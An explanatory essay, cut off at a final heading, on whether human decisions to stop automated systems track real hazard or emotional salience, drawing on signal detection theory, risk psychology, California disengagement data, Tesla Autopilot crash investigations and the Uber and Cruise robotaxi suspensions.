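# Do human decisions to halt AI systems track real hazard or emotional salience?

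## How to tell whether a stop follows hazard or salience

People who oversee an automated system can usually stop it, but this power does little good unless they use it at roughly the right moments. A stop, or halt, is any human act that interrupts an automated system, from refusing one action to shutting down a whole service. Examples include a test driver taking the wheel of a self-driving car, a regulator suspending a fleet of robotaxis, a stock exchange halting trading, and a software developer refusing a command that an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) has asked to run.

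Hazard here means the probability of harm if the system keeps running, weighted by how bad the harm would be. Salience means how strongly a cue draws attention or provokes feeling, regardless of its bearing on hazard. A screech of tyres is salient, and so is a machine that begs its user not to switch it off. Hazard and salience often occur together, which is largely why it is hard to tell which one people respond to. But some dangers are silent hazards, with no striking cue at the moment of decision, such as a wrong unit in a dosage table, and many alarming sights involve no danger.

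### Four outcomes, two separate skills

At any moment the person either stops the system or lets it continue, and continuing would either cause harm or not. If it would cause harm, stopping the system is a hit and letting it continue is a miss. If it wouldn't, letting it continue is a correct pass and stopping it is a needless stop, which psychologists call a false alarm. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* gives the example of someone who looks out of the window each morning to decide whether to cycle or drive to work. Driving on a day that stays dry is a false alarm, and cycling into the rain is a miss.

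Signal detection theory starts with how often a person stops the system at hazardous moments (the hit rate) and how often they stop it at harmless ones. *Beyond detection rate* describes the evidence at each moment as a point on a single scale. Hazardous moments tend to fall higher on the scale than harmless ones, but the two distributions overlap, and the person picks a threshold, which is how much evidence they want before they stop the system. Sensitivity is how far apart the two distributions are for that person, which reflects how well they can tell danger from safety.

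*Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* gives the usual measure of sensitivity, d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve. Suppose one operator stops at 84% of hazardous moments and 16% of harmless ones, for a d′ of about 1 − (−1) = 2. A second operator stops at 98% of hazardous moments and 50% of harmless ones, for a d′ of about 2 − 0 = 2. The second operator makes about three times as many needless stops because they require less evidence before stopping, but they tell danger from safety as well as the first.

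So an operator can be cautious without being biased. *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* measures bias as the distance between the threshold a person uses and the best threshold for the situation, which depends on how common hazards are and how good or bad each outcome would be. Similarly, *Beyond AI advice* (2026) found that leaning towards accepting an AI system's advice improves results when the AI is more accurate than the person and can hurt them when it is less accurate. Overall accuracy can conceal these biases. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that two designs for AI assistance can produce equal accuracy while shifting users' thresholds differently, and reports that expertise in the subject did not prevent these shifts.

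Sensitivity also has a limit that the person cannot raise by trying harder. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats monitoring as signal detection. Its first question is whether the relevant cues are accessible, observable and timely, and only then whether the overseer can notice them. The cues for a silent hazard may not meet those first conditions.

### The best threshold

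Let p be the probability that the system will cause harm if it keeps running. Let L be the loss from a missed hazard and C the loss from a needless stop. This assumes that a stop prevents the harm.

If the person stops, there is a chance of 1 − p that the stop was needless, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C. If the person lets the system carry on, the expected cost is p × L. Stopping is the cheaper choice when

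p × L > (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to p > C / (C + L).

With C = 1 and L = 99, the threshold is 1/100, or 1%. An operator who stops right at that threshold is acting correctly, even though 99 out of 100 stops will be needless. A high count of needless stops therefore doesn't prove panic by itself, though people often cite it as proof. If a missed hazard is only four times as bad as a needless stop, the threshold rises to 20%, and stopping at 1% would be indefensible.

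Medicine has used this reasoning for decades. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer derived two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease, because a doctor can order a test before deciding whether to treat. Below the lower threshold, the doctor should do nothing. Above the upper one, the doctor should treat without testing. Between them, the test is worth its risks. Many people who supervise machines have a similar middle option, such as slowing the system down or reading the log before they decide.

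People adjust their thresholds, though apparently not far enough. *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude* reports that when expectations and rewards changed, people moved their thresholds in the right direction but short of the point that would have earned them the most. Each analysis had about 200 participants. An operator whose stakes have just risen from L = 9 to L = 99 may well become more cautious and still be too slow to stop, with no emotion involved.

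### An operator who follows vividness

Suppose a system takes 10,000 actions, of which 100 are hazardous. Twenty of the hazardous actions are vivid, meaning they look alarming, and so are 400 of the 9,900 harmless ones. The operator responds only to vividness, stopping 90% of vivid actions and 1% of the rest.

| Actions | Number | Stopped | Let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous, vivid | 20 | 18 | 2 |
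| Hazardous, plain | 80 | 0.8 | 79.2 |
| Harmless, vivid | 400 | 360 | 40 |
| Harmless, plain | 9,500 | 95 | 9,405 |

The operator catches about 19 hazards and makes 455 needless stops. About 4% of the roughly 474 stops hit a real hazard, compared with 1% of all actions, so a stopped action is four times as likely to be hazardous as the average action. But the operator misses 81% of the hazards, so a correlation between stops and hazard isn't enough to show that the oversight works.

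The operator's stops correlate with hazard only because vivid actions are hazardous more often than plain ones (20 in 420, or 4.8%, against 80 in 9,580, or 0.84%). Among vivid actions, the operator stops 90% of both the dangerous and the harmless ones. Checking whether stops correlate with hazard is therefore too weak a test, because almost any cue with some connection to danger will pass it.

With C = 1 and L = 99, letting everything run would produce a total loss of 9,900, and by coincidence so would stopping everything. This operator's total loss is about 8,494, with 455 from needless stops and about 8,039 from misses, which saves 14% of the avoidable loss. An operator who made the same 455 needless stops but caught 80 of the hazards would have a total loss of 2,435.

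Telling the operator to stop more often would make things worse here, because nearly all the additional stops would be of plain actions. The operator cannot tell these actions apart, and their hazard rate of 0.84% is below the 1% threshold, so each extra stop would on average do more harm than good. For someone who can see only vividness, the best available policy is to stop every vivid action and no plain one. The operator needs a better cue, which changing the threshold won't provide. A single d′ and a single threshold for the whole record can also mislead, because they blend vivid and plain actions whose stop rates differ ninetyfold.

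### Why psychologists expect salience to matter

Three lines of research bear on the question, and they have held up unevenly.

The affect heuristic is the most direct. *The affect heuristic* (Slovic, Finucane and colleagues, 2007) defines affect as the quality of goodness or badness that a person feels about something, consciously or not. This feeling arises quickly, and the hypothesis is that people consult it in place of a harder calculation. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, tested this on 54 psychology students, who rated the risk and the benefit of 23 items such as pesticides and air travel. In the world, risky things tend to be useful, because people would otherwise ban them. But the students tended to rate riskier items as less beneficial, as they would if one overall feeling drove both answers. Half the students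 had only 5.2 seconds to rate each item. The correlation between rated risk and rated benefit, averaged across individuals, was −0.45 with the time limit and −0.33 without it, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. The time pressure is relevant because people make many stop decisions in seconds.

A second experiment in the same paper tested whether information about a technology's benefits changed its perceived risk, and whether information about its risks changed its perceived benefit. Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated it with 1,552 people and found the same inverse relationship between perceived risk and perceived benefit, except that telling people a technology had few benefits did not raise its perceived risk. They also note that neither study shows that feeling causes the pattern, since less emotional reasoning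 could produce it too.

*Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001) makes a stronger claim: when people's immediate emotional reaction to a risk differs from their considered view of it, the emotion often drives their behaviour. The two diverge because feelings depend on factors such as how vividly a person can picture the outcome, and respond only weakly to probability. In experiments where participants waited for a possible electric shock, their bodily arousal rose with the strength of the shock but was about the same at every probability above zero. If the same holds for operators, it is a serious problem for the threshold rule, because the correct decision under that rule may depend on whether the probability of harm is 0.1% or 5%, and operators would feel about the same at both.

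One of their studies resembles a stop decision. They asked 115 students to imagine riding in a taxi and discovering that the driver was drunk, with no other transport and five miles to walk. The students thought they would be more worried than the average student and more likely to get out. Those who saw a larger difference in worry also tended to see a larger difference in the likelihood of getting out (a correlation of 0.58). The hazard was identical for everyone, so it cannot explain this pattern. However, the choices were imagined, and students' flattering views of themselves could explain part of the result.

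The best-known figures on how people respond to probability come from Rottenstreich and Hsee, as described by Loewenstein and colleagues. People would pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $20 and $18 to avoid a 99% chance, but $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a brief painful shock and only $10 to avoid a 99% chance. The finding deserves some caution because FORRT's catalogue entry for *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* lists one replication attempt, which tested a companion prediction about emotionally attractive prizes and failed, with a small effect in the opposite direction. *Money does not stink* provides better support. Its participants gambled over unpleasant odours and over money losses equal to what each would pay to avoid the smell. The outcomes were real, and participants were less sensitive to probability when the loss was an odour.

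The third idea, availability, is the best known, but its most famous illustration has the weakest evidence. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) asked people to estimate yearly deaths from 41 causes. They concluded that people overrate dramatic causes such as homicide and underrate quiet ones such as diabetes, in line with newspaper coverage. They also found that participants could not correct their errors when told to avoid them. But when Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, reanalysed the original data along with two later studies, only newspaper coverage was reliably skewed towards dramatic causes. People overrated those causes only in the 1978 data. Across the three datasets, the evidence was about seven to one in favour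 of no difference between people's estimates for dramatic and quiet causes.

Pachur's result is about how people estimate frequency, and he notes that it doesn't settle how risky something feels. An operator could sensibly estimate how often a kind of failure happens and still press the stop button mainly when a failure looks frightening. Asking people about hazards is therefore a poor substitute for observing what they stop.

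### When a feeling is good evidence

A respectable opposing view is that feelings are a fast summary of experience and that people decide worse without them. Its supporters usually cite a card game devised by Antoine Bechara, Antonio Damasio and colleagues. Players drew from four decks. Two paid $100 a card but had occasional losses large enough to lose players money overall, while the other two paid $50 and were safer. Healthy players began to show a physical stress response just before reaching for a bad deck. Patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex showed no such response, went back to the bad decks sooner after a loss, and often went bankrupt despite understanding the game.

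Loewenstein and colleagues reply that the fear helped because the experimenters had made the frightening decks the bad ones. If the decks with occasional large losses had paid better overall, the fearless patients would have done better. I think this is right, and it changes the question from whether feelings are rational to whether the alarming things in a given job are the dangerous ones.

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) gives the most useful account of when intuition can be trusted. Kahneman had long studied the errors of intuition and Klein its successes, and they were surprised to find that they mostly agreed. Skilled intuition requires an environment with regular, valid cues and long practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback. Nurses in neonatal intensive care could spot infants with life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, at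 first without being able to explain how. Researchers later identified the cues, some of which were new to the medical literature. Experienced fire commanders also notice signs that a building is about to collapse. Stock pickers and long-range political forecasters have no comparable regularities to learn from, however many years they practice.

A person's confidence doesn't show which situation they are in. Kahneman and Klein find that correct and faulty intuitions feel the same from the inside, and that professionals with real skill at one task often carry their confidence over to a related task at which they have no skill. Worse, people in some environments learn the wrong lesson from experience. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to predict which patients on the ward would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients'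 tongues without washing his hands, and so infected the people he had picked out.

### What a stop hides, and two clean tests

Operators who stop machines have a milder version of the physician's problem. Nothing bad happens after a stop, whether or not it was needed, so operators can take every quiet outcome as confirmation that they were right. When they stop a machine, they don't get the feedback that Kahneman and Klein require.

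Researchers face the same gap. In the invented example, the log would record 474 stops and, if somebody noticed the damage, 81 harms among the 9,526 actions that went ahead. Readers couldn't identify the 19 stops that prevented harm, and the log would be consistent with all 474 having done so or none. Researchers therefore have to find out what would have happened without the stop, for instance by simulating the rest of the drive after a driver takes over, or stage the hazards so that they know the answer in advance.

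Once hazard is known, two comparisons can show whether stops follow hazard or salience. The first is between vivid and plain hazards that are equally dangerous. Someone who follows hazard will stop both equally often, while the invented operator stops 90% of the vivid ones and 1% of the plain ones. The second is between actions that are equally vivid but differ in hazard. Someone who follows hazard will stop the more dangerous actions more often, while the invented operator will stop both at the same rate. Real people will probably respond to both hazard and vividness, so it is more useful to measure the size of each effect.

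The first comparison can mislead when vivid actions are more dangerous on average, because a person with no other information *should* then stop them more often, as the 4.8% and 0.84% above illustrate. A difference in stop rates counts against the person only if they could have known that the hazard was the same, either because the experimenter told them or because a readable cue was available.

The cleanest design sets hazard and salience against each other. Loewenstein and colleagues cite an insurance study in which Eric Johnson and colleagues (1993) did this with a single change of wording. People offered to pay more for flight insurance against death from terrorist acts than for flight insurance against death from all possible causes. The second policy covers everything the first does and more, so no belief about how often terrorism occurs can justify paying less for it.

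## Drivers who take back control from self-driving software

Companies that test self-driving cars on public roads usually put a trained driver behind the wheel, ready to take over. The industry calls it a disengagement when either the driver or the software switches off the automated driving. From 2014 until April 2026, California required companies to report disengagements, which produced a long public record of people stopping an automated system. Although the record is useful for counting stops, it is a poor guide to whether the car was about to do anything dangerous.

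### The California record

The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for legislators, describes the old rule for reporting disengagements. A company had to report one when it detected a failure of the technology or when safe operation required the test driver to take immediate control. A similar test applied to cars with nobody at the wheel. The rule didn't cover simulation, private roads, testing in other states, simpler driver-assistance systems or commercial services running under a deployment permit.

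The last annual figures before the rule changed came out in February 2026. *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026), a press release from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), reports more than 9 million test miles between December 2024 and November 2025, nearly half of them driverless. The previous year's total was 4,498,066, according to Escalon Times' *Test miles logged by autonomous vehicle permit holders*. By June 2026, 36 companies held a permit to test with a driver, down from a peak of 58.

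The campaign group Consumer Watchdog, which opposes the rapid rollout of robotaxis, published figures for three companies in *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*.

| Company | Test miles, 2025 | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

On these numbers, Nuro's cars disengaged about 94 times as often per mile as Zoox's. Nuro's rate had roughly tripled from one disengagement per 2,044 miles a year earlier. Consumer Watchdog treats this as evidence that the technology isn't ready, and it might be. But the rate would also rise if Nuro had moved to harder streets or told its drivers to be more careful. The DMV warns that the reports are not designed for comparing companies.

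### Who stopped the car, and what they wrote down

In a US Department of Transportation study, *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)*, Khan, LeMaster and Najm (2024) examined the reports for 2022 and 2023 and counted 14,778 disengagements. Human drivers initiated 86% of them (89% in the first year and 84% in the second). Khan et al. note that drivers acted out of caution in some of these cases, but don't say how many.

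They could hardly have done so from the text. Each report has a free-text field for the facts that caused the disengagement, but companies mostly pasted in stock phrases. Khan and colleagues found only 542 distinct descriptions, each used for an average of 27 disengagements. An earlier study they describe had to discard about 147,000 of roughly 160,000 disengagements from 2014 to 2018, because the two companies that reported them had labelled every human takeover "operator takeover".

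Khan and colleagues sorted the descriptions by the part of the driving software that seemed to be at fault. Prediction, the software's forecast of what other road users will do, was the largest category, with 24% of the reports with a known cause. Planning the car's own path came second at 21%. These shares changed a lot between years. Planning fell from 30% of reports in 2022 to 9% in 2023, partly because different companies were filing. Apple submitted 73% of the reports in the first year and 49% in the second.

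Baş Kaman and Yücel (2025), in *Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety Through Chaid Modeling*, tried to extract more information from the written descriptions in 17,406 reports from 2021 to 2023. They cleaned the descriptions, extracted recurring words and phrases, and used a statistical technique to group expressions with related meanings into a smaller set of main causes. They then built decision trees with CHAID, a method that splits the reports by whichever factor best separates them on a chi-square test and keeps splitting the resulting groups until no significant difference remains. The factors included the manufacturer, the location, the season and the causes drawn from the text. One aim was to predict whether the driver or the software had ended the automated driving.

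The main predictors were planning inconsistencies, detection failures and hardware malfunctions. Disengagements also peaked in summer and autumn, which may reflect when companies test. Drivers initiated 14,936 of the disengagements, or 86%. This matches the share in the federal study but isn't independent confirmation, because two of the three years overlap with that study. The share also varied widely between companies. Drivers initiated all 728 of Motional's disengagements and 494 of Waymo's 674.

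Hardware was the main cause of 1,321 of the 2,470 disengagements that the software initiated, and perception was the main cause of only 63. Drivers' reports, by contrast, often paired the word "driver" with "perception", "detection" and "inaccurate". A computer can readily detect that a sensor has stopped sending data, but if it fails to detect a pedestrian, it usually has no way of detecting that mistake. Test drivers are there largely to catch such perception errors, so the fact that they initiate most disengagements doesn't by itself suggest that they are jumpy.

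Neither study can go much further, because the reports record only stops. They omit moments when a driver felt uneasy but let the car continue, and moments when a driver should have felt uneasy but didn't. Without these cases, researchers can't calculate a hit rate, however thoroughly they analyze the text.

### Why companies want drivers to take over when uneasy

Some of the needless stops are deliberate. In Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us* (2019), the self-driving car consultant Brad Templeton writes that safety drivers learn to disengage if they feel at all uncomfortable. Khan and colleagues also report that companies instructed drivers to disengage if they had any doubts.

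The threshold rule from the previous section shows why this is sensible. A needless takeover loses a few seconds of automated driving, while a missed hazard can kill someone. If a crash is 10,000 times as bad as a needless takeover, the driver should take over whenever the probability of a crash exceeds about 0.01%. Nobody can judge a probability that small in the time available, so "if in doubt, take over" is a reasonable substitute. It also leaves time to react, because a driver who waits until a crash looks likely may be too late to prevent it.

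The instruction makes the data harder to use later because the criterion for stopping is a feeling. Robohub's *California publishes robocar intervention reports* points out that what counts as a doubt differs from driver to driver and from company to company. Two fleets with identical software could therefore report very different numbers of disengagements.

### Replaying the drive without the driver

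Counterfactual replay is an attempt to recover what the takeover concealed. Engineers start from the car's recording of the scene, remove the driver's intervention and let the driving software continue in a simulator. They then check what the simulated car would have done. Templeton lists five things they might find:

- The driver was overcautious and there was no problem.
- The situation was tricky, but another road user was at fault.
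- The car would have done something undesirable but not dangerous.
- The car would have done something dangerous without any consequences, such as drifting out of its lane when no one was there.
- The car would have hit something, with results anywhere from a harmless touch to a death.

The fourth outcome is hard to interpret because hazard is a probability of harm, and a single replay shows only whether harm would have occurred on that occasion. A driver who stops a car from drifting into an empty lane was right to intervene, even though the replay ends without a collision. To measure the hazard, engineers would have to run the scene many times with other cars in slightly different places.

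A second difficulty is that other road users may react when the driver brakes. The recording shows how a cyclist behaved near a braking car, so the engineers need a model of what the cyclist would have done if the car had kept going. The result is only as accurate as that model, which usually belongs to the company whose software is being tested.

Few published figures show what share of takeovers prevented a collision. Google, whose self-driving project became Waymo, gave one in its first report to California, which covered September 2014 to November 2015. Google listed 69 takeovers that it considered necessary for safety, and its simulations indicated that the car would otherwise have hit something in 13 of them, or 19%. The share for all takeovers must have been lower, because the 69 excluded those that Google considered unnecessary for safety.

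Khan and colleagues report that Waymo still ran such simulations and disregarded disengagements where nothing bad would have happened. That is a defensible reading of a rule about what safe operation "requires", but it means the public record omits Waymo's needless disengagements and may include those of other companies. Outsiders therefore can't calculate what share of disengagements was needless, either at Waymo or at the other companies.

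### A road test that graded each takeover

A small study from the Technical University of Munich avoids some of these problems because the researchers had the full logs and published their grading. For *Disengagement Analysis and Field Tests of a Prototypical Open-Source Level 4 Autonomous*, Seegert, Oefinger and colleagues (2026) fitted a Volkswagen van with a modified version of Autoware, an open-source driving system. Over four days in September 2025, the van made 26 rides on a suburban route that included city streets, rural roads and some highway. It drove 236 km under its own control and had 30 disengagements, about one every 8 km.

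An expert then reviewed the data from each disengagement and assigned it to one of five levels.

| Level | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Critical safety failure | An accident was highly probable without the intervention |
| Precautionary (recoverable) | The software was misbehaving but would probably have recovered |
| Regulatory violation | The van was about to break a traffic rule, with no immediate physical danger |
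| Operational deadlock | The van had stopped safely and could not work out how to continue |
| False positive | The van was operating safely and legally, and the driver intervened out of discomfort or caution |

Six of the 30 disengagements (20%) were false positives. Going by the researchers' descriptions, eight others were deadlocks, most of them behind vehicles parked in the lane. The van was already stationary in these cases, so there was no danger to judge. Excluding them, six of 22 interventions (27%) were false positives.

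Many of the other takeovers were clearly justified. In eight cases the software lost track of an object. One of these was a bus directly ahead, and the van began to accelerate toward it. The software also misread a red light three times. Twice the link between the computer and the van failed in the middle of a turn, which nearly sent the van off the road.

Five of the six false positives happened as the van approached an object that the software had detected. Seegert and colleagues attribute these to a lack of trust and suggest that the van should show the driver how confident its software is. This is plausible, but the driver's caution looks fairly reasonable. The software sometimes lost track of objects in front of the van, and from the driver's seat an approach probably looks much the same whether the object is tracked or lost. Approaching an object was a valid cue, since the software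 really did fail in that kind of situation, but the driver had no second cue to separate the dangerous approaches from the harmless ones.

The study's grading relied on one annotator's judgement, which the researchers acknowledge is subjective, and they didn't ask the drivers what they had seen or feared. Thirty events on one route cannot establish a general rate, and the study did not look for hazards that the driver let pass. Still, it shows that a team with access to the logs can separate needless stops from necessary ones. The van still needed a driver who could intervene at traffic lights. It passed 312 of 316 (98.7%) without a disengagement, but the other four amounted to an intervention roughly every 60 km.

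### Ordinary drivers and the feeling of risk

Most people who supervise a car's software are owners of partially automated cars, not test drivers. These cars steer and control their speed, but the driver must watch the road and take over when necessary. The best-known examples are Tesla's Autopilot and the more ambitious system Tesla sold as Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta.

Nordhoff and De Winter (2023), in *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation*, interviewed 103 users of self-driving software about why they switch it off. Many of their reasons concerned plausible hazards. People took over when the car steered towards adjacent traffic or ran a red light, and when they expected the software to fail in bad weather or on an unusual road. Other reasons had little to do with danger. Some drivers were embarrassed by how the car behaved in front of other motorists, wanted to spare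 a nervous passenger, or enjoyed driving.

The interviews show that drivers have these motives, but not how often each one leads to a takeover. The interviewees were 91% male, came from online Tesla communities, and explained their behaviour from memory. A driver who took over in sudden alarm may also give a more respectable reason afterwards.

Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024), in *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, reanalysed the same interviews to compare how safe people felt with whether the car had done what they wanted. They searched the transcripts for passages that mentioned both a driving task, such as braking, and a feeling of safety or trust, then classified each passage by hand. Across four tasks, their counts add up to 37 passages in which people felt unsafe, and in all 37 the car had failed to do what the driver wanted. The car had also failed to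 do what the driver wanted in 13 of the 54 passages in which people felt safe.

Drivers seem to feel unsafe almost only when the car does something they don't want, but such behaviour is far from enough to make them feel unsafe. One driver felt safe despite sudden braking because he kept a foot near the accelerator and could override it. A car can also be in danger while doing what the driver wants. Suryana and colleagues had no measurements of speed or distance, and a car moving smoothly towards an obstacle the driver hadn't noticed would have counted as doing what was wanted.

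To compare felt risk with physical risk, researchers need to measure both. Two common physical measures are time headway, which is how long a car would take to reach the current position of the vehicle in front, and time to collision, which is how long until the two would collide if neither changed speed. These measures can differ widely. A driver 7 metres behind another car, with both at 50 km/h, has a headway of half a second, but the time to collision is infinite because the gap isn't closing. If the car in front brakes, the time to collision can quickly fall below one second, a threshold researchers often use to identify near misses.

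In *That's close enough* (2010), Lewis-Evans, De Waard and Brookhuis used a driving simulator to test how felt risk changes with headway, the time gap to the car ahead. Forty people followed a car travelling at 50 km/h at set headways between 0.5 and 4 seconds, and rated the risk after each drive. Ratings were low or zero at long headways, began to rise noticeably at around two seconds, and kept rising as the gap shrank.

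Felt risk therefore rose with physical risk, but only over part of the range. A driver with a four-second gap has twice as much time to respond as one with a two-second gap, yet participants barely felt the difference. Their feeling of risk rose clearly only once the gap fell below a threshold. That may be good enough for following a car in plain view, where people have had years of practice and quick feedback. It is less adequate for supervising software, because the feeling comes late and only if the driver is looking. The participants were also driving themselves, and someone who has handed over the steering might not feel the same rise at the same point.

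### Visible hazards that drivers missed

The strongest evidence of missed hazards comes from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. In 2021 it began to investigate crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot had struck stationary emergency vehicles. By the time it expanded the investigation in June 2022, it had examined 16 such crashes. Where video was available, the scene would have been visible to the driver for an average of eight seconds before impact, enough time for a car at 100 km/h to travel more than 200 metres.

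In the 11 of these crashes with detailed data, no driver took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact, though every car had detected hands on the wheel. Autopilot disengaged less than one second before impact on average, so a driver who relied on it for a warning would have had almost no time to respond.

NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024 after reviewing 956 crashes. It set aside about half, for instance because there was too little data or another vehicle was at fault. In 211 of the rest, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle even though an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The hazard would have been visible for at least five seconds in 59 crashes, and for at least ten seconds in 19 of those. In most crashes with usable data, drivers braked or steered late, if at all.

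This doesn't necessarily contradict the idea that people respond to vividness. Many of the emergency scenes were at night, with flashing lights, flares or cones, which are among the most conspicuous things on a road, but they can only attract a driver who is watching it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, could produce the same result in a driver who is watching, because someone who sees the lights may assume that the car has detected them too.

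The fire engine in these crashes was easy to notice, but the evidence that Autopilot had failed to respond to it, the absence of braking, was much less salient. Until the moment when the car should start braking, the driver feels no difference between a car that will brake and one that won't. Drivers who wait for the software to do something alarming will therefore miss the failures in which it does nothing. Such a failure is a silent hazard in the sense defined earlier, even when the obstacle has flashing lights.

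The investigation established that drivers sometimes fail to respond even with ample time to act, and that having their hands on the wheel doesn't prove they are paying attention. It doesn't show how often they fail, because NHTSA started from crashes and its data exclude the many times drivers saw a parked fire engine and braked. Tesla had recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen the alerts meant to keep drivers attentive. On the day NHTSA closed the investigation, it opened another into whether the recall was adequate.

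Test drivers and ordinary drivers appear to err in opposite directions, although the evidence comes from different kinds of records. The Munich driver's only job was to supervise an unreliable prototype, and the driver intervened needlessly in a fifth of cases. The Tesla drivers in NHTSA's files supervised a system that worked well most of the time. After many uneventful miles, an owner has good reason to relax and has had almost no practice at spotting the rare failure.

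### California replaces the disengagement report

California adopted new rules for autonomous vehicles on 28 April 2026. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes them as the most comprehensive in the country. The rules let the DMV restrict a fleet without suspending its permit. They also end disengagement reporting. A company that tests with a driver must instead report each time the driver takes over in response to a "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure".

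The dynamic driving task is all the moment-to-moment work of driving, including steering, braking, watching the road and signalling, but not choosing the destination. California DMV's *Order to Adopt* defines the relevant failure as a malfunction, in the automated driving system or elsewhere in the vehicle, that stops the software from "reliably performing its portion of the dynamic driving task" for a sustained period. The definition includes degraded or inhibited system performance.

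California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says that disengagement reporting "did not provide meaningful safety insights" because it included precautionary and routine interventions. It says the new data should reflect "actual performance issues rather than operational decisions or conservative safety practices". According to the department's earlier *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*, commenters on the draft rules had proposed the new measure to avoid burdensome over-reporting of routine deactivations, and the department agreed. The industry collectively opposed expanding disengagement reporting, so it had an interest in the outcome.

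The argument is fair, but the department's account of its old rule is slightly odd. The department says the rule required companies to report any deactivation, including precautionary ones, but the legal definition covered only detected failures and takeovers that safety required. Each company decided for itself which takeovers safety required. Waymo used a simulator to decide, while others seem to have counted nearly every takeover.

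The new trigger depends on the system's condition instead of the driver's unease, which should remove many needless stops from the record. It could also remove necessary ones, depending on how companies interpret "malfunction". Khan and colleagues describe a study that attributed 69% of disengagements in the 2021 reports to insufficiencies, where the software worked as built but wasn't good enough for the situation, and only 14% to faults. In the Munich study, a driver intervened when an oncoming car emerged from behind a bus too late for the van to react. Nothing had broken, but the van's planning software had no way to anticipate traffic it couldn't see. If a company decides that such a case isn't a malfunction, a takeover that prevented a crash will go unreported. The phrase about degraded performance may be broad enough to prevent this, but the department will have to enforce that reading.

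The rules also require companies to report hard braking by the software during testing, regardless of how anyone felt about it or whether the company considers it a failure. The department defines hard braking as a deceleration above 5 metres per second squared that lasts at least half a second and cuts the car's speed by at least 3 metres per second, on roads with a limit of 35 miles per hour or more. These reports will include some emergencies that no driver noticed. They will miss cases in which the software should have braked and didn't, which will still be recorded only if a driver takes over in time or a crash is reported.

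Monthly reporting began on 26 August 2026, under a schedule in California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026). The new reports should give a cleaner count of system failures than the old ones did. They will be less useful for studying drivers, because they no longer have to include precautionary takeovers made without a system failure.

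## Regulators and companies that suspend robotaxis

A regulator or company that suspends a robotaxi fleet stops hundreds or thousands of cars and usually has days to study logs and footage first, while a test driver stops one car and has a second or two to decide. The extra time should help regulators and companies base their decisions on the real hazard. But they also answer to the public, which often learns about robotaxi failures from short clips on social media.

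### Uber and Cruise

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The test driver had been looking at a phone. The next day, Uber halted its tests in every city. Police released the dashboard video on 21 March, and five days later Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, suspended Uber's testing in the state. In his letter to the company, Ducey called the video "disturbing and alarming".

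The governor had little other evidence. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, didn't finish its report until November 2019. It found that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, then repeatedly reclassified her and discarded the record of her movement each time. The software's designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Once the software registered an emergency, it waited a second before braking, a delay Uber had built in to avoid false alarms. These faults were a hazard to other pedestrians too, which justified the stop, although Ducey couldn't yet have known about them.

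Ducey's order had no end date and set no conditions for lifting it. Uber closed its Arizona operation and returned to public roads in Pittsburgh that December, driving at low speed, in daylight and with two employees in each car.

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, got a milder response at first. In August 2023, days after a state commission let it run a commercial service around the clock, its cars blocked emergency responders, froze at intersections and collided with a fire engine. According to the California State Assembly paper, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit at the time. It chose instead to negotiate a voluntary 50% cut in Cruise's fleet.

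On 2 October a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car. The car stopped, then drove on and dragged her 20 feet. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. The DMV said Cruise had shown officials footage that ended before the dragging, which it learned about from another government agency. A law firm that Cruise hired later reported that employees had tried to play the full video in meetings with regulators but had internet trouble, and that they never mentioned the dragging.

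This suspension addressed a real hazard, though the dragging is also horrible to picture and a human driver caused the first impact. Cruise's recall notice described a software fault that made the car misclassify the collision as a side impact and try to pull over. The missing footage was also evidence about hazard, because a regulator relies heavily on what a company reports, and if the company leaves out the worst part of a crash, its other reports become less reliable too. The omission made it easier to defend suspending the whole driverless service, when the software fault alone might have justified a narrower response. Cruise never regained its driverless permits, and General Motors later stopped funding the service.

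### Waymo leaves the freeways twice

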